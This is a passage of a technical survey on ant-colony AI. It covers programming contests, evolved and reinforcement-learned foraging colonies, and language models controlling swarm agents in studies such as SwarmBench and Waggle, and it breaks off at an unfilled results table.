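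Averaging also gives an area with a lot of food a stronger scent than an area with one piece, while the basic search uses only distance. The reviewer was not sure that the stronger scent helped much. Entrants who used blocking could vary it by goal, so that ants blocked most of the scent of food, which needs only one or two ants, but let the scent of an enemy hill through. Memetix, who came 10th, did not use blocking.

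Walls mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Fifik sent his ants towards areas they hadn't seen for a long time, but his calculation ignored walls, so in mazes the ants pressed against a wall to reach the ground behind it. His program came 948th. A later version, which counted only squares that an ant could walk to, beat the earlier one in 59.6 per cent of games and lost 9 per cent. He had also improved how the program fought, so the new treatment of walls does not account for the whole gain.

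### Moving as a group in a fight

During the contest, a participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI Challenge Ants* predicted that good local fighting would distinguish the top programs. Fifik's test games support this. He played his improved program against several others on all 93 of the contest's two-player maps. Against the program that had come 382nd, it finished with more ants in two thirds of the games but still lost nearly half the games.

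Fights are hard to plan because the value of one ant's move depends on what the ant beside it does in the same turn. Suppose two red ants are each one step out of range of a blue ant. If both advance and the blue ant stays where it is, red kills it without loss. If only one advances, each side loses an ant. If each red ant decided by tossing a coin, half the time exactly one would advance.

Choosing the moves of the whole group together takes a lot of computation, because each ant multiplies the number of joint moves and the enemy's possible replies multiply it again. With five ants on each side, there are about 9.8 million pairs of joint moves to consider. Splitting a battle into separate fights can reduce the number of joint moves for twenty ants from about 95 trillion as one group to 12,500 in total as four groups of five.

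The winner, Mathis Lichtenberger of Germany, who competed as xathis, used a search of this kind. According to Fifik, the program divided the ants into groups, tried a group's possible moves and checked each one against the enemies' possible moves. This is a form of minimax, which assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply to each move and picks the move that leaves the best result. *AI Challenge* adds that the program discarded most moves early to save time.

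An entrant who writes as nhaehnle, and whose program had mostly ranked in the top 20 before a last-minute update, found minimax too cautious on its own. The example with two red ants shows why. Suppose killing an enemy is worth 1 point and losing an ant costs 1.5, since nhaehnle's program normally valued its own ants more highly. Suppose also that the blue ant will either stay or retreat:

| Red's move | Blue stays | Blue retreats | Worst case | Average |
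|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One advances | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Neither advances | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax rules out sending one ant alone, but it gives attacking together and doing nothing the same score. The average gives the attack a higher score. nhaehnle's program could use either rule and learned during the game which would have done better against the current opponent. xathis's program also took into account the distance from the enemy, which can break such ties in favour of advancing.

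Another leading entrant, a1k0n, published his approach before the deadline. He sampled moves at random and gradually favoured those that worked well against the enemy's likely moves. Other entrants then described their own approaches. The entrant in 71st place wrote in *AI Challenge 2011 Results* that he would not have reached the top 200 without copying some of these ideas.

### A winner without an overall strategy

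xathis held first place for almost the whole contest, and he did so with the first version of his program. Afterwards he wrote that he didn't really have an overall strategy. His program did not take account of how many ants it had, how much territory it held or which turn it was. It treated all enemies the same and behaved no differently when it was losing. Apart from orders that moved ants away from their own hills, he wrote, "every move i make depends entirely on the local environment of the ant".

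In the discussion *AI Challenge Ants Post Mortem* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, the commenter gwern quoted this passage and remarked on "how dumb and how local" the basic strategy was. Another participant thought the LessWrong community could certainly do better. A third asked why anyone should expect much better play to be possible, since some games, like tic-tac-toe, aren't very deep. Someone replied that the winner had ignored a lot of information, and that there had been too few entries to show that nobody could use it well.

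Skill clearly made a large difference over most of the ranking, unlike in tic-tac-toe, where any two careful players draw. Fifik's improved program, which was much stronger than the version that came 948th out of 7,897, won 3.2 per cent of its games against xathis's program and lost 55.9 per cent, finishing with 48 fewer ants on average. The results don't show how much better than the winner a program could have been. Another entrant, GreenTea, apparently took first place for a couple of hours near the end, which could mean that the best programs were approaching a limit or only that two people had similarly good ideas.

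Other entrants' experience gives some support to simple rules. Two weeks before the deadline, nhaehnle had already reached the top 100 with a program that sent the nearest ant to each piece of food, moved the other ants towards the enemy and searched for good moves in fights. He later wrote a coordinated attack on enemy hills but switched it off because it was too aggressive and wasted ants. He said that this version was simple and that he had not felt like improving it, so its failure doesn't show that coordinated attacks were a bad idea. Programs with a strategy for the whole map may have lost because their authors had less time to perfect them than xathis, who had started during the test phase, before the contest opened, and did most of his testing on unofficial servers.

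The winning program was only partly simple. It had no plan for the game as a whole, but the reviewer in *AI Challenge* called its combat search highly polished. One LessWrong participant noted that the winner had built mechanisms for coordinating ants, especially in fights.

### Local rules by choice

LessWrong users also disagreed about whether the ants were individuals. One called them "dots that you move around". Another replied that a programmer who writes one rule for every dot, with no constraint on the group as a whole, is treating the dots as individuals with their own decision rules.

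This is a reasonable description of such a program, but not of the winner's. The game gave his program everything his ants saw. To decide where ants without a more urgent task should go, the program searched outwards from all visible ants of every colony at once and marked the border where its own area met an enemy's. An ant walking to this border followed a simple rule, but no single ant saw enough to map the border. In a fight, the program chose the moves of several ants together.

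xathis could have added a global plan at any time and left it out because he did well without one. An ICFP ant had no such option. His victory is therefore evidence that a program with pooled information can beat thousands of others without long-term planning. To find out how the same ants would have done if each had known only what it could see itself, someone would have to run the program again with that restriction and compare the results.

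Some of the coordination might survive such a restriction. If two red ants run the same program and can see each other and the same blue ant, they can separately work out that both should advance. This fails when they see different things, for example if one can also see a second blue ant approaching. Ants of one colony must also avoid stepping onto the same square in phase 1 of each turn, because both would die. A central program only has to check its list of orders to prevent this, while separate ants would need to see each other and have a rule for which one gets the square.

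To spread ants over the map, Fifik tried a method closer to decentralised control. Each ant calculates how much map coverage would improve if it moved, and sends this number to its neighbours. It moves only if its number is higher than all of theirs. If four ants in a row have 5, 8, 3 and 6, the second and fourth move, and then the ants calculate again. Fifik liked that a few ants covered a large area around the hill, and that when a new ant appeared, the ones at the edge moved outwards to make room.

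He could not use the method in the contest because his version could handle only about 20 ants, even with three seconds per turn. In a real swarm, each ant would do its share of the calculation in parallel, but in the contest one program had to do all of it within the colony's time limit. The rules therefore put decentralised methods at a disadvantage even when they produced good behaviour.

MATLAB's Army Ants contest, in which the ants acted separately, helps to separate the importance of fighting from the effect of central control. A colony scored 100 for moving all the sugar to its anthill, 0 for moving none, and less than 0 if the sugar ended up farther away. One board in MathWorks' *Army ants finals* (2008) was meant for battle, and the winner used what was left of its army to carry the sugar home. Seven successive leaders of the contest all scored 100 on that board against MathWorks'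 sample colony. Fighting well was therefore also decisive without a central commander, and separate ants could fight well enough to rout a weak opponent. The contest had no centrally controlled colony, so it can't show how much better joint moves would have been.

CodinGame, a site for programming contests, built the opposite tendency into the rules of its 2023 ant game. A player explains in the forum thread *Spring Challenge 2023* that an attack needs an unbroken chain of ants back to the attacker's base, and that the chain is only as strong as the cell with the fewest ants. A chain of four cells with 10, 10, 3 and 10 ants has a strength of 3, but spreading the same 33 ants almost evenly raises it to 8. An ant at the far end of a long chain cannot tell from its own cell that it is needed elsewhere.

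## Colonies whose behaviour is evolved or learned

Entrants in the ant contests chose their ants' rules themselves, even when they let a computer tune the numbers. A computer can also search for the rules, starting from random controllers and keeping those that score well. Evolutionary methods do this by breeding a population of controllers over many generations. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller while it plays, making actions more likely when they lead to reward.

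### One ant on a broken trail

Jefferson, Collins and colleagues asked in *The Genesys System* whether evolution could write a whole program. They placed one simulated ant at the start of a crooked trail of 89 squares on a 32 × 32 grid and gave it 200 time steps to follow the trail. The ant sees only whether the square directly ahead belongs to the trail. In each step it can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trail has gaps that get harder to cross further along. An ant's fitness, or score, is the number of trail squares it visits.

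Each ant was a finite-state machine with up to 32 states, which the researchers wrote as a string of 453 bits. Evolution then worked like this:

1. Create 65,536 random strings and run each ant on its own copy of the trail.
2. Keep the highest-scoring ants, between 1 and 10 per cent of the population, and discard the rest.
3. Pick pairs of survivors at random, splice each pair's strings together and flip a few bits, until there are 65,536 new ants.
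4. Repeat from the first step with the new ants.

For comparison, the researchers designed a five-state machine by hand. Whenever it loses the trail, it turns right up to four times to look around and then steps forward anyway. It takes 314 steps to complete the trail, so it scores 81 in the 200 allowed. The researchers also scored about 1.35 billion random machines. Ten of these reached 81 and none did better. In a typical evolutionary run, every generation from 52 onwards contained machines with the perfect score of 89, and the computer had tested only about 3.5 million machines by then.

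One perfect ant, named Joyner, had 13 states and finished in exactly 200 steps. It made the first left turn by turning right three times. The trail begins with three right turns, so evolution had favoured efficient right turns early on. Jefferson and colleagues stated that the task required only the ability to follow this trail, not trails in general, and Joyner's logic fitted the trail's gaps and corners.

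The task became a standard test for search methods under the name "artificial ant problem". Chivilikhin, Ulyantsev and Shalyto (2013), in *Solving Five Instances of the Artificial Ant Problem with Ant Colony Optimization*, cite a proof that no machine with fewer than seven states can finish the original trail in 200 steps. They found a seven-state machine that finishes it in 189. Their method sends artificial ants over a graph in which each node is a complete machine and each edge is one small change to it. It needed about 32 million evaluations on average to find a seven-state solution, compared with 1.8 billion for a genetic algorithm. A plain hill-climber, which makes one random change at a time and keeps it unless the score falls, needed about 47 million. With 13 states allowed, their method needed 0.63 million, so requiring the smallest possible controller can make the search about 50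 times longer.

None of this concerns cooperation. The artificial ant has no nestmates, and the trail is part of the map.

### Colonies that did not learn to cooperate

Robert Collins and David Jefferson, of the same group at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved on to whole colonies in a program called AntFarm. Each ant's controller was a small neural network. A string of bits specified the position and strength of every connection, and a genetic algorithm worked on these strings (Collins and Jefferson, *An artificial neural network representation for artificial organisms*). According to Vaughan (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Retrieval with Evolving Neural Network*, AntFarm's main aim was cooperative foraging, which never evolved.

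The Los Angeles Times' *Bugs with Byte* (1990) describes the two researchers' evolving ants at generation 240, when thousands of simulated ants lived in colonies that had to gather food and store it in their nests. The first generation had not looked for food. By generation 240, the ants left the nest to search, but generally only to the south or southeast. One colony collected food but dropped it in the wrong place, and Jefferson expected it to have no descendants.

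*Ant Colony*, a hobbyist's account of trying to replicate AntFarm, helps to explain why foraging is hard to evolve. All ants in a colony had the same network, each colony foraged alone, and the best colonies bred. Random colonies deliver no food, so a score based only on deliveries could not have ranked the first colonies. The programmer therefore gave points for covering ground, picking up food, walking back towards the nest, and dropping the food there. *Ant Colony* reports fairly impressive foraging after thousands of generations, although after 7,000 some colonies still neglected half the map.

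The programmer also gave points for dropping pheromone while carrying food. The ants evolved to do this, but they never evolved to follow the trails back to the food. Trails are useful only if some ants leave them and others follow them. A mutation that produces one habit without the other brings no extra food, so selection does not favour it.

Vaughan avoided half of this problem by building the marking in. The ants automatically picked up food, left pheromone while carrying it and dropped it at the nest. Evolution only had to find a network that chose each ant's direction from 13 inputs, including the position of the strongest nearby mark and the direction of the nest. Vaughan reports that the evolved network effectively mimicked a hand-written set of five rules, but gives no scores for it. The hand-written rules failed when the ants could no longer sense where the nest was, because the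 ants wandered and left marks everywhere.

*Emergence of a Multi-Agent Architecture and New Tactics* (1996) evolved a foraging colony using genetic programming, which breeds programs instead of strings of bits, and attributed part of the colony's speed to cooperation that emerged among the ants. This was eight years before Panait and Luke's *Learning Ant Foraging Behaviors* (2004), which Vaughan credits with the first evolved pheromone foraging. AntFarm's failure therefore shows the limits of its method and available computing power, not that evolution can't produce cooperation.

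### Evolving players for contests

In 2007 the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO) held Ant Wars, a contest in which entrants had to evolve their players. Each player controlled one ant on a grid that wrapped round at the edges, and the ant that collected more food won. *Winning ant wars* describes how a Polish team evolved the winner, BrilliAnt, using coevolution, in which a program's success depends on the other programs in the same evolving population.

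The team chose parents by having programs from the population play one another and breeding the winners, without calculating a fitness score for each program. Jaskowski, Krawiec and Wieloch (2008) proved that this "fitnessless" selection behaves just like an ordinary evolutionary algorithm if the outcomes are transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The cycle among three programs in Axelrod's first tournament breaks that condition. The proof does not cover games with such cycles, though BrilliAnt's victory shows that the method can work in practice. *Automatic Generation of 2-AntWars Players* covers a version of the game with two ants per player.

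*Evolving the Strategies of Agents for the ANTS Game*, by Carpio, García-Sánchez and colleagues, describes a program entered in the 2011 AI Challenge. The program had a fixed list of priorities: attack a visible enemy hill, otherwise collect food, otherwise fight, otherwise explore. It came 2,076th. After the contest, the team evolved five of its parameters, such as the greatest distance an ant would walk for food, using a population of 64 over 20 generations, but the program still commanded every ant centrally.

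One fitness measure counted only the game score, while a second broke ties by the opponent's score and then by the number of ants on each side. Against the program that had come 993rd, colonies evolved under both measures reached the maximum score of 3 on the first map. The colony evolved on score alone finished with an average of 84 ants to the opponent's 67, and the colony evolved with tie-breaks finished with 155 to 3. The score-only measure could not distinguish between programs that already had the maximum score, so it could not select for further improvement.

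Carpio and colleagues report wins over the 993rd-placed program on all six maps. On one map, however, the evolved colony finished with a single point, the starting score for a colony with one hill. It had about 9 ants to its opponent's 12, and if neither side had taken a hill, the game was a draw. The evolved program scored almost nothing against the programs that had come 165th and 1st. It had also evolved on the same maps and against the same opponents used for the final results, and the 993rd-placed program always played the same way, so the wins do not show that the evolved program would have climbed a thousand places in the contest. Tuning its parameters could not make up for its lack of the planned combat that the leading programs used.

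### Learning as a colony

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a neural network that turns what a unit senses into a probability for each possible action. The unit plays, and the program compares the reward that followed each action with the predicted reward. It then adjusts the network to make the action more likely in that situation if the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several units learn in the same environment at the same time.

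The ants in a colony usually share one neural network, an arrangement called parameter sharing. A single game with 200 ants and 2,000 ticks provides 400,000 decisions to learn from, and a habit that one ant discovers is immediately available to all. As in SWARM, identical ants can still take different roles if the network receives each ant's ID number as an input.

The designer must also decide whether to reward ants individually or together. If each ant is rewarded only for the food it delivers, it has no reason to spend time marking a trail for others. A shared reward, such as the colony's total, removes that conflict but makes it hard to tell which ants contributed. Because the ants all learn at the same time, an action that worked earlier may also fail later as the others change their behaviour.

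### Which ant earned the food?

Suppose three ants, A, B and C, forage behind a wall with one narrow gap, and only one ant fits on a square. Together they usually deliver 6 pieces of food. In one game, A and B happen to find a rich pile near the gap and deliver 5 and 3 pieces, while C stands in the gap for much of the game and delivers nothing. The total is 8, which is 2 more than usual, so with a shared reward all three ants receive the signal +2, and C becomes more likely to stand in the gap.

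To correct this, the program can rerun the game without C, leaving everything else the same. With the gap free, A and B deliver 11 pieces. C's contribution is therefore 8 − 11 = −3, and C should stand in the gap less often. The same calculation works for the other two:

| Ant | Colony's total without it | Its contribution | Signal from the shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +5 | +2 |
| B | 5 | +3 | +2 |
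| C | 11 | −3 | +2 |

The shared reward can also penalise C for useful work. In an unlucky game, C carries home 2 pieces and the others bring only 1 each. The total of 4 is 2 below the usual figure, so C receives −2. Without C the colony would have delivered 2 pieces, so C's contribution was +2.

C's goal still agrees with the colony's after this correction. C's actions don't affect what the colony delivers without C, so an action that raises C's contribution by 1 also raises the colony's total by 1.

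C would eventually learn the same thing from the shared reward if the other ants' luck were independent of C's behaviour, because good and bad luck would cancel out, but this takes more games in a larger colony. If the deliveries of 199 other ants each vary independently by about one piece from game to game, the total varies by about 14 pieces, the square root of 199. The program would then have to average about 200 games to detect an action of C's that is worth one piece.

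Comparing a colony's result with what it would have been without a given ant is especially useful for trails. Suppose an ant delivers 1 piece of food and leaves a trail by which its nestmates deliver 20 more. If they would have delivered only 4 without the trail, the ant's contribution is 21 − 4 = 17, although it carried only one piece. But if two ants reach the last piece together and either could have carried it home, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

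Rerunning the game once for each of 200 ants takes a lot of computation, so many methods instead train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the colony will do. During training, the critic can use the whole map and every ant's action to estimate what would have happened if one ant had acted differently. The ants' own network receives only what an ant can sense, so the ants can act without the critic once training ends. This arrangement is known as centralised training with decentralised execution.

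A colony trained in this way is still decentralised in the sense that matters for an ant game, because no ant receives the critic's knowledge during play. Unlike real ants, however, these ants do not have to organise their own learning. The hardness results for decentralised decision problems also still apply when a critic is used, so training may stop at a colony program far from the best.

### Learning to leave and follow marks

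Reinforcement learning has the same circular problem that evolution had in the *Ant Colony* project, because units have to forage well to leave useful marks but need useful marks to forage well. In 2020 Samuel Shaw and colleagues described ForMIC, a foraging method designed to address this problem. They started with easier situations and made them gradually harder, blocked some plainly unhelpful actions, and added units that did not learn, so that enough marks were present early in training. The resulting controllers gathered more than earlier foraging methods in simulations, including some with team sizes and conditions that training had not covered. The training needed this extra help because reward for food alone was not enough.

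Marks can also do the learning themselves. Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, derived a link between pheromone and a simple learning rule, using a model of nematode worms that choose between patches of food. The chance that the next worm chooses a patch is proportional to the patch's pheromone multiplied by its natural attractiveness. After each choice, every mark shrinks to a fraction ρ of its old strength (so ρ is one minus the evaporation rate), and the chosen patch gains a deposit Q. If P is the probability of choosing a patch, then P changes as follows:

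- for the patch the worm chose, the new P is P + s(1 − P);
- for every other patch, the new P is P − sP.

The step s equals QA / (ρS + QA), where A is the attractiveness of the chosen patch and S is the sum of mark times attractiveness over all patches before the choice. Cross learning, a rule for a single learner choosing between options, has exactly this form, with the step equal to a learning rate times the reward.

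For example, if two patches each have an attractiveness of 1 and marks of 3 and 1, a worm chooses the first with probability 0.75. If a tenth of each mark evaporates and the deposit is 1, then s = 1 / (3.6 + 1), or about 0.22. When a worm chooses the first patch, its probability rises to 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25, or about 0.80. Calculating directly from the new marks, 3.7 and 0.9, gives the same result, since 3.7 / 4.6 is about 0.80.

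The total mark in this example levels off at 10, so s becomes 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1, the same as the evaporation rate. In a steady colony with equally good patches, the evaporation rate therefore acts as a learning rate, and marks that fade faster make the group learn and forget faster. Gains and losses in P cancel out on average when the patches are equally good, so only chance moves the group. If one patch is better, choosing it produces a larger step, and the group drifts towards it.

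Vellinger and colleagues then simulated 100 runs in which the food moved after a group of worms had settled on a patch. The group relocated in only 13 per cent of them. When 10 per cent of the worms ignored pheromone but still deposited it, the group relocated in every run. The groups that failed to relocate resemble Goss and colleagues' ants, which stayed on the longer branch, and the worms that ignored pheromone resemble the erratic ants that helped Shiraishi and colleagues' simulated colonies.

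The evidence for real pheromone is weaker than the match suggests. The derivation assumes that a patch's attractiveness never changes, but the experiment changes it. Taken literally, the choice formula would send every worm to the new patch as soon as the old one's attractiveness fell to zero. The group gets stuck because the simulation learns from a store of past rewards, which represents pheromone on the ground. This may be more realistic for ants at a fork, which can't sense from there that a distant pile has gone. The 10 per cent that ignored pheromone also had an advantage that exploring ants would lack, because they chose directly by food quality.

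When the store was small, which is equivalent to fast evaporation, the group adapted quickly whether or not any worms ignored the marks, but when it was large, having even 1 per cent of worms ignore them could help. In the unchanging case, the model closely fit recordings of 299 real worms, but the researchers had adjusted the pheromone deposit to fit the same recordings. They also list what the model leaves out, including that real worms can come to avoid a pheromone that once attracted them.

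Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tried to steer a colony that does not learn. Its 300 ordinary ants follow fixed rules. They form trails or tight clusters when they sense pheromone well and respond to it with little error, and wander at random when they sense it poorly and respond erratically. The researchers added 30 trained agents, all running the same network, which could influence the ants only by leaving pheromone. They rewarded the agents for thin, unbranched trails with ants on them, not for food.

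The trained units left more pheromone than the ordinary ants, so the extra amount alone might have explained any improvement. To check, the researchers replaced them with 30 ordinary ants that left the same larger amount. They scored the shape of the trails on a scale on which 0 is the upper limit, and runs with good trails typically scored above −1.6. Averaged over 42 combinations of sensing and error, the results were:

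| Colony | Average score |
|---|---|
| 300 ordinary ants | −5.99 |
| 300 ordinary ants and 30 that leave extra pheromone | −3.63 |
| 300 ordinary ants and 30 trained units | −1.43 |

The extra pheromone therefore explains part of the gain, but it mostly produced clusters, and it was the trained units' movements that turned clusters into trails. The average score only just passes −1.6, and the scores varied by about as much as the average itself, so some runs fell short. When the ants sensed poorly and moved erratically, some still failed to follow the trained units' trails.

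### Larger worlds

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built several environments much more complex than foraging tasks. MAgent (2017) simulated simple grid worlds with hundreds to a million units. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) used small battles from *StarCraft II* and gave each unit its own controller with a limited view, whereas the StarCraft contest for complete programs lets one program command the whole army. Researchers later randomised the challenge's starting positions and unit types after finding that agents could win some battles while ignoring nearly everything they saw.

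In Neural MMO, which OpenAI released in 2019, many agents compete for food and water in one large world. Agents from larger populations explored more of the map. DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) tests whether trained agents can cope with partners they have never met, which scores earned with familiar partners don't measure. Agents that train together may settle on habits that work only among themselves, much as one colony's code for trail marks would mean nothing to another.

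In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, also from 2019, the hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Later the seekers learned to get into shelters by riding on top of a box, which exploited the simulated physics in a way the researchers had not anticipated. Training used a critic with access to the full game state, but each agent acted only on its own view.

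Performance in trail-based colonies is less settled as of 2026. Of the ten networks that Pitteri and colleagues trained, seven produced good trails across the whole range of ants, two were good with occasional failures, and one produced no trails. A researcher who can test each network can discard the failures, but an untested network from this method might not work. Progress is difficult to compare between studies because ForMIC measured food, Vellinger and colleagues measured how quickly a group moved to a new patch, and Pitteri and colleagues scored the shape of the trails. Studies of the artificial ant problem use a shared score, but that problem has only one ant.

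### What a trained colony is evidence for

Successful training shows that a search process can find the behaviour from the reward, senses and starting conditions the researchers supplied. This is a stronger finding than a hand-written program provides, because the programmer may have written in the solution. How much stronger depends on what else the researchers supplied. In hide-and-seek, the researchers gave no points for building shelters. In the *Ant Colony* project, the programmer rewarded marking directly, so the marking shows only that the ants responded to the reward. Vaughan's ants had to learn to follow marks, but not to leave them.

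Failing to evolve or learn a behaviour proves less than succeeding, because a longer run, a larger population or a better sequence of lessons might have worked. For example, a genetic algorithm needed 1.8 billion attempts on average to find the seven-state ant, and a researcher with time for only a hundred million might have concluded that no such ant existed.

Success at a shared task also does not show that the ants needed one another, since the SWARM colony earned much of its score before its trails worked. Training with a shared reward or a critic given full information doesn't change that, because both favour whatever raises the total. An ant's contribution in the three-ant example doesn't measure cooperation either, since an ant that works entirely alone and delivers 5 pieces gets a contribution of +5.

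## Language models as the members of a swarm

Unlike a neural network trained for foraging, which starts with no information about food or nests, a large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, very probably including accounts of how ants forage. Researchers can therefore put one in control of a unit without further training, by describing the unit's situation in words and prompting the model for an action.

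### Nine versions of one prompt

In 2025, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to control NetLogo's ants. At every step, NetLogo sent the model a prompt for each ant. One part, the same for all ants, assigned the model the role of an ant in a two-dimensional simulation, gave rules for collecting food and listed the possible actions. The other part gave the pheromone and nest scent around that ant, whether it was at the nest, how much food was on its square and whether it was carrying any. The model returned five settings for whether to move forward, which way to turn, and whether to pick up food, drop food or drop pheromone. It received nothing from earlier steps, so the ants had no memory.

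The researchers began with a general description of the task and changed the prompt whenever the ants went wrong:

| Version | Change to the prompt | Effect on the ants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description, with scents as numbers | Often moved away from stronger scents and dropped pheromone unexpectedly |
| 2 | Nest scent takes priority over pheromone when carrying food | Still inconsistent; ants without food turned aimlessly near the nest |
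| 3 | States in a full sentence whether the ant is at the nest and carrying food | Picked up and dropped food correctly |
| 4 | Ants without food should follow the strongest pheromone | Found food more easily where there was a trail |
| 5 | Scents as directions, such as "Front", instead of numbers | Followed scents much more consistently |
| 6 | Drop pheromone at food and while carrying it | Made stronger trails, which led others to food |
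| 7 | Use nest scent "only" when carrying food | Stopped going home without food |
| 8 | With nothing to follow, leave the nest area and turn at random | Explored further, but favoured some turns |
| 9 | "Random" becomes an allowed answer for turning | Searched a wider area |

By the ninth version, the prompt was close to an English translation of Wilensky's rules, and NetLogo had taken over two of the model's tasks. From the fifth version onwards, NetLogo compared the scents and gave the model only the direction of the strongest. In the ninth, NetLogo also chose left or right whenever the model answered "random". The earlier bias probably arose because the researchers had set the model to always give its most likely answer, so two ants in the same situation would nearly always have received the same instruction.

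Under the final prompt, an ant could face at most 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 different situations, if the amount of food is ignored. The strongest pheromone and the strongest nest scent could each be ahead, left, right or absent, and the ant could be at the nest or not, on food or not, and carrying food or not. Yet a run with ten ants and 1,000 steps needed 10,000 requests. The researchers could have asked the model about each situation once and stored the answers in a table. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could follow written foraging rules, but not that it could devise them.

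Over five runs, the colony of ten model-driven ants collected about 85 units of food on average, the same as ten ants with the original rules. The model-driven colony was more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 7 units compared with 20. A mixed colony, with five ants of each kind, collected about 95 units and started bringing food home at around step 20, compared with step 40 for the others. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that the rule-based ants handled routine work efficiently while the model-driven ants adapted better to uncertainty. The mixed colony's advantage may also be due to chance, because its 10-unit lead over the rule-based colony is only about one standard error with so much variation and so few runs.

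The same researchers tried a looser prompt on a flock of 30 birds, with the model steering five of them. The prompt named Reynolds' three principles and left the model to calculate each new heading. The model often turned birds the wrong way until the prompt said that headings followed the compass convention. Asking for a short explanation before the heading also improved the answers considerably. Even with the final prompt, the five birds tended to stay at the edge of the flock, where they collided less than the others.

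### SwarmBench: five tasks and a narrow view

SwarmBench, presented in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, May 2025), leaves more of the strategy to the models. Each agent has its own copy of a model and a prompt that explains the task and the physics. For the Transport task, the prompt also lists the main steps: find an obstacle, have five agents push it out of the exit together, then leave. An agent sees a five-by-five square of cells centred on itself, labelled with map coordinates, and a record of its last five rounds. It can send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters, which reaches any agents in its view in the next round. Control is therefore decentralised, but the agents communicate directly and leave no marks on the ground.

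The researchers ran 13 models five times on each of five tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | How the group scores | Best model | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | One point each time agents or walls block all four sides of a prey that moves two cells per round | o4-mini, 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Synchronization | One point each time all agents switch their lights to the same state, alternating between on and off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.6 | 0.2 |
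| Foraging | One point for each piece of food brought to the nest | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.8 | 0 |
| Flocking | Progress towards a given formation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Transport | For each agent that leaves through a blocked exit, the share of time remaining | DeepSeek-R1, 0.71 | 0 |

No model led every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest total, 27.4, compared with 26.6 for o4-mini and 25.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these totals add up points that measure different things. Scores also varied greatly between runs. For example, Claude's 12.6 in Synchronization had a standard deviation of 9.6.

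Transport was the hardest task. The obstacle in the exit weighs 5, and each agent pushes with a force of 2 but uses 1 to move itself, so five agents have to push in the same direction at the same time. Eleven of the 13 models never got an agent out. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, each succeeded in only one of five runs, which follows from their standard deviations being exactly twice their averages.

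Ruan and colleagues tested groups of 8, 12 and 16 agents, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Transport improved with more agents, Pursuit went best with 12, and Foraging got worse as the group grew, probably because agents blocked one another near the food and the nest. Widening the agents' view from three cells to five generally helped, but widening it to seven made little difference and slightly lowered the Transport score.

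Ruan and colleagues illustrate four ways in which groups failed:

- Movement bias: agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku kept drifting in one direction although the prey was elsewhere.
- Information silo: some agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash formed a cluster and worked with each other but not with the rest of the group.
- Traffic jam: agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet crowded into a small area and blocked access to food or the nest.
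- "Memory of a goldfish": agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash forgot where the nest was once it had dropped out of their record of the last five rounds, and had to find it again.

SWARM's ants avoided the last problem by storing their displacement from the nest. A SwarmBench agent could do something similar by repeating the nest's coordinates in every message, because the record includes its own messages. This would use up part of the 120 characters.

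The content of the messages was only weakly related to success. Measures of physical behaviour, such as how far agents moved and how often they pushed together, were generally more closely related to the scores than features of the messages, such as the share of digits and how similar the messages were. But in Pursuit the best single predictor of the score was the share of digits, a rough sign that agents were sharing coordinates, and in Synchronization it was the length of the messages.

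Agents reacted to messages. In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than its own observations did. These results are correlations across runs with different models, so they can't show what the messages caused. A stronger model may write more precise messages and also play better for other reasons. Measuring the effect of messages requires comparing runs with and without them.

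### Signals that expire: Waggle

In September 2026, *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues) made this comparison with up to 64 agents, and also trained a model for swarm work instead of relying on a general one. Every agent in a Waggle swarm runs the same copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. An agent doesn't know how large the group is or who its neighbours are, and can tell them apart only by random labels that change from game to game.

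At each update, an agent receives its own observations, a move that a fixed program proposes from those observations, its neighbours' latest signals, and its current commitment, if any. A commitment is a claim that the agent is prepared to act on, such as that the prey is to the east. The model then simultaneously decides what to do, what to signal and whether to change the commitment.

Signals expire. Each one has a lifetime of at most eight rounds, and an agent that passes a signal on must shorten its lifetime by at least one. Old news therefore dies out, much as evaporation removes old pheromone. A signal also has a level of support from 0 to 4 and a level of conflict. In SwarmBench, the program tells an agent that a claim is ready for commitment when all of the following hold:

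1. At least two neighbours are signalling the claim.
2. Their levels of support add up to at least 8.
3. None of them reports a conflict.
4. The directions they indicate roughly agree.

Two neighbours are thus enough only if both report full support. The rule resembles the quorum of house-hunting ants, except that a Waggle agent can drop its commitment when new evidence contradicts it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule counts neighbours rather than original sightings. Two neighbours repeating one agent's mistake therefore look like independent confirmation.

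The small model learned to imitate GPT-4o's answers to 6,912 example situations. Further training taught it to make the same decision when only the labels or the order of its neighbours changed, and to predict what its neighbours would signal next.

The controls used the same contacts and proposed moves. Some agents sent nothing, some exchanged ordinary messages that did not persist, and some followed a hand-written rule with expiring signals. The table shows the results with 64 agents. The last column comes from Silo-Bench, a set of 30 tasks in which each agent holds part of the data and the group must combine the parts to find the answer.

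| Method, 64 agents | Pursuit | Foraging | Synchronization | Silo-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
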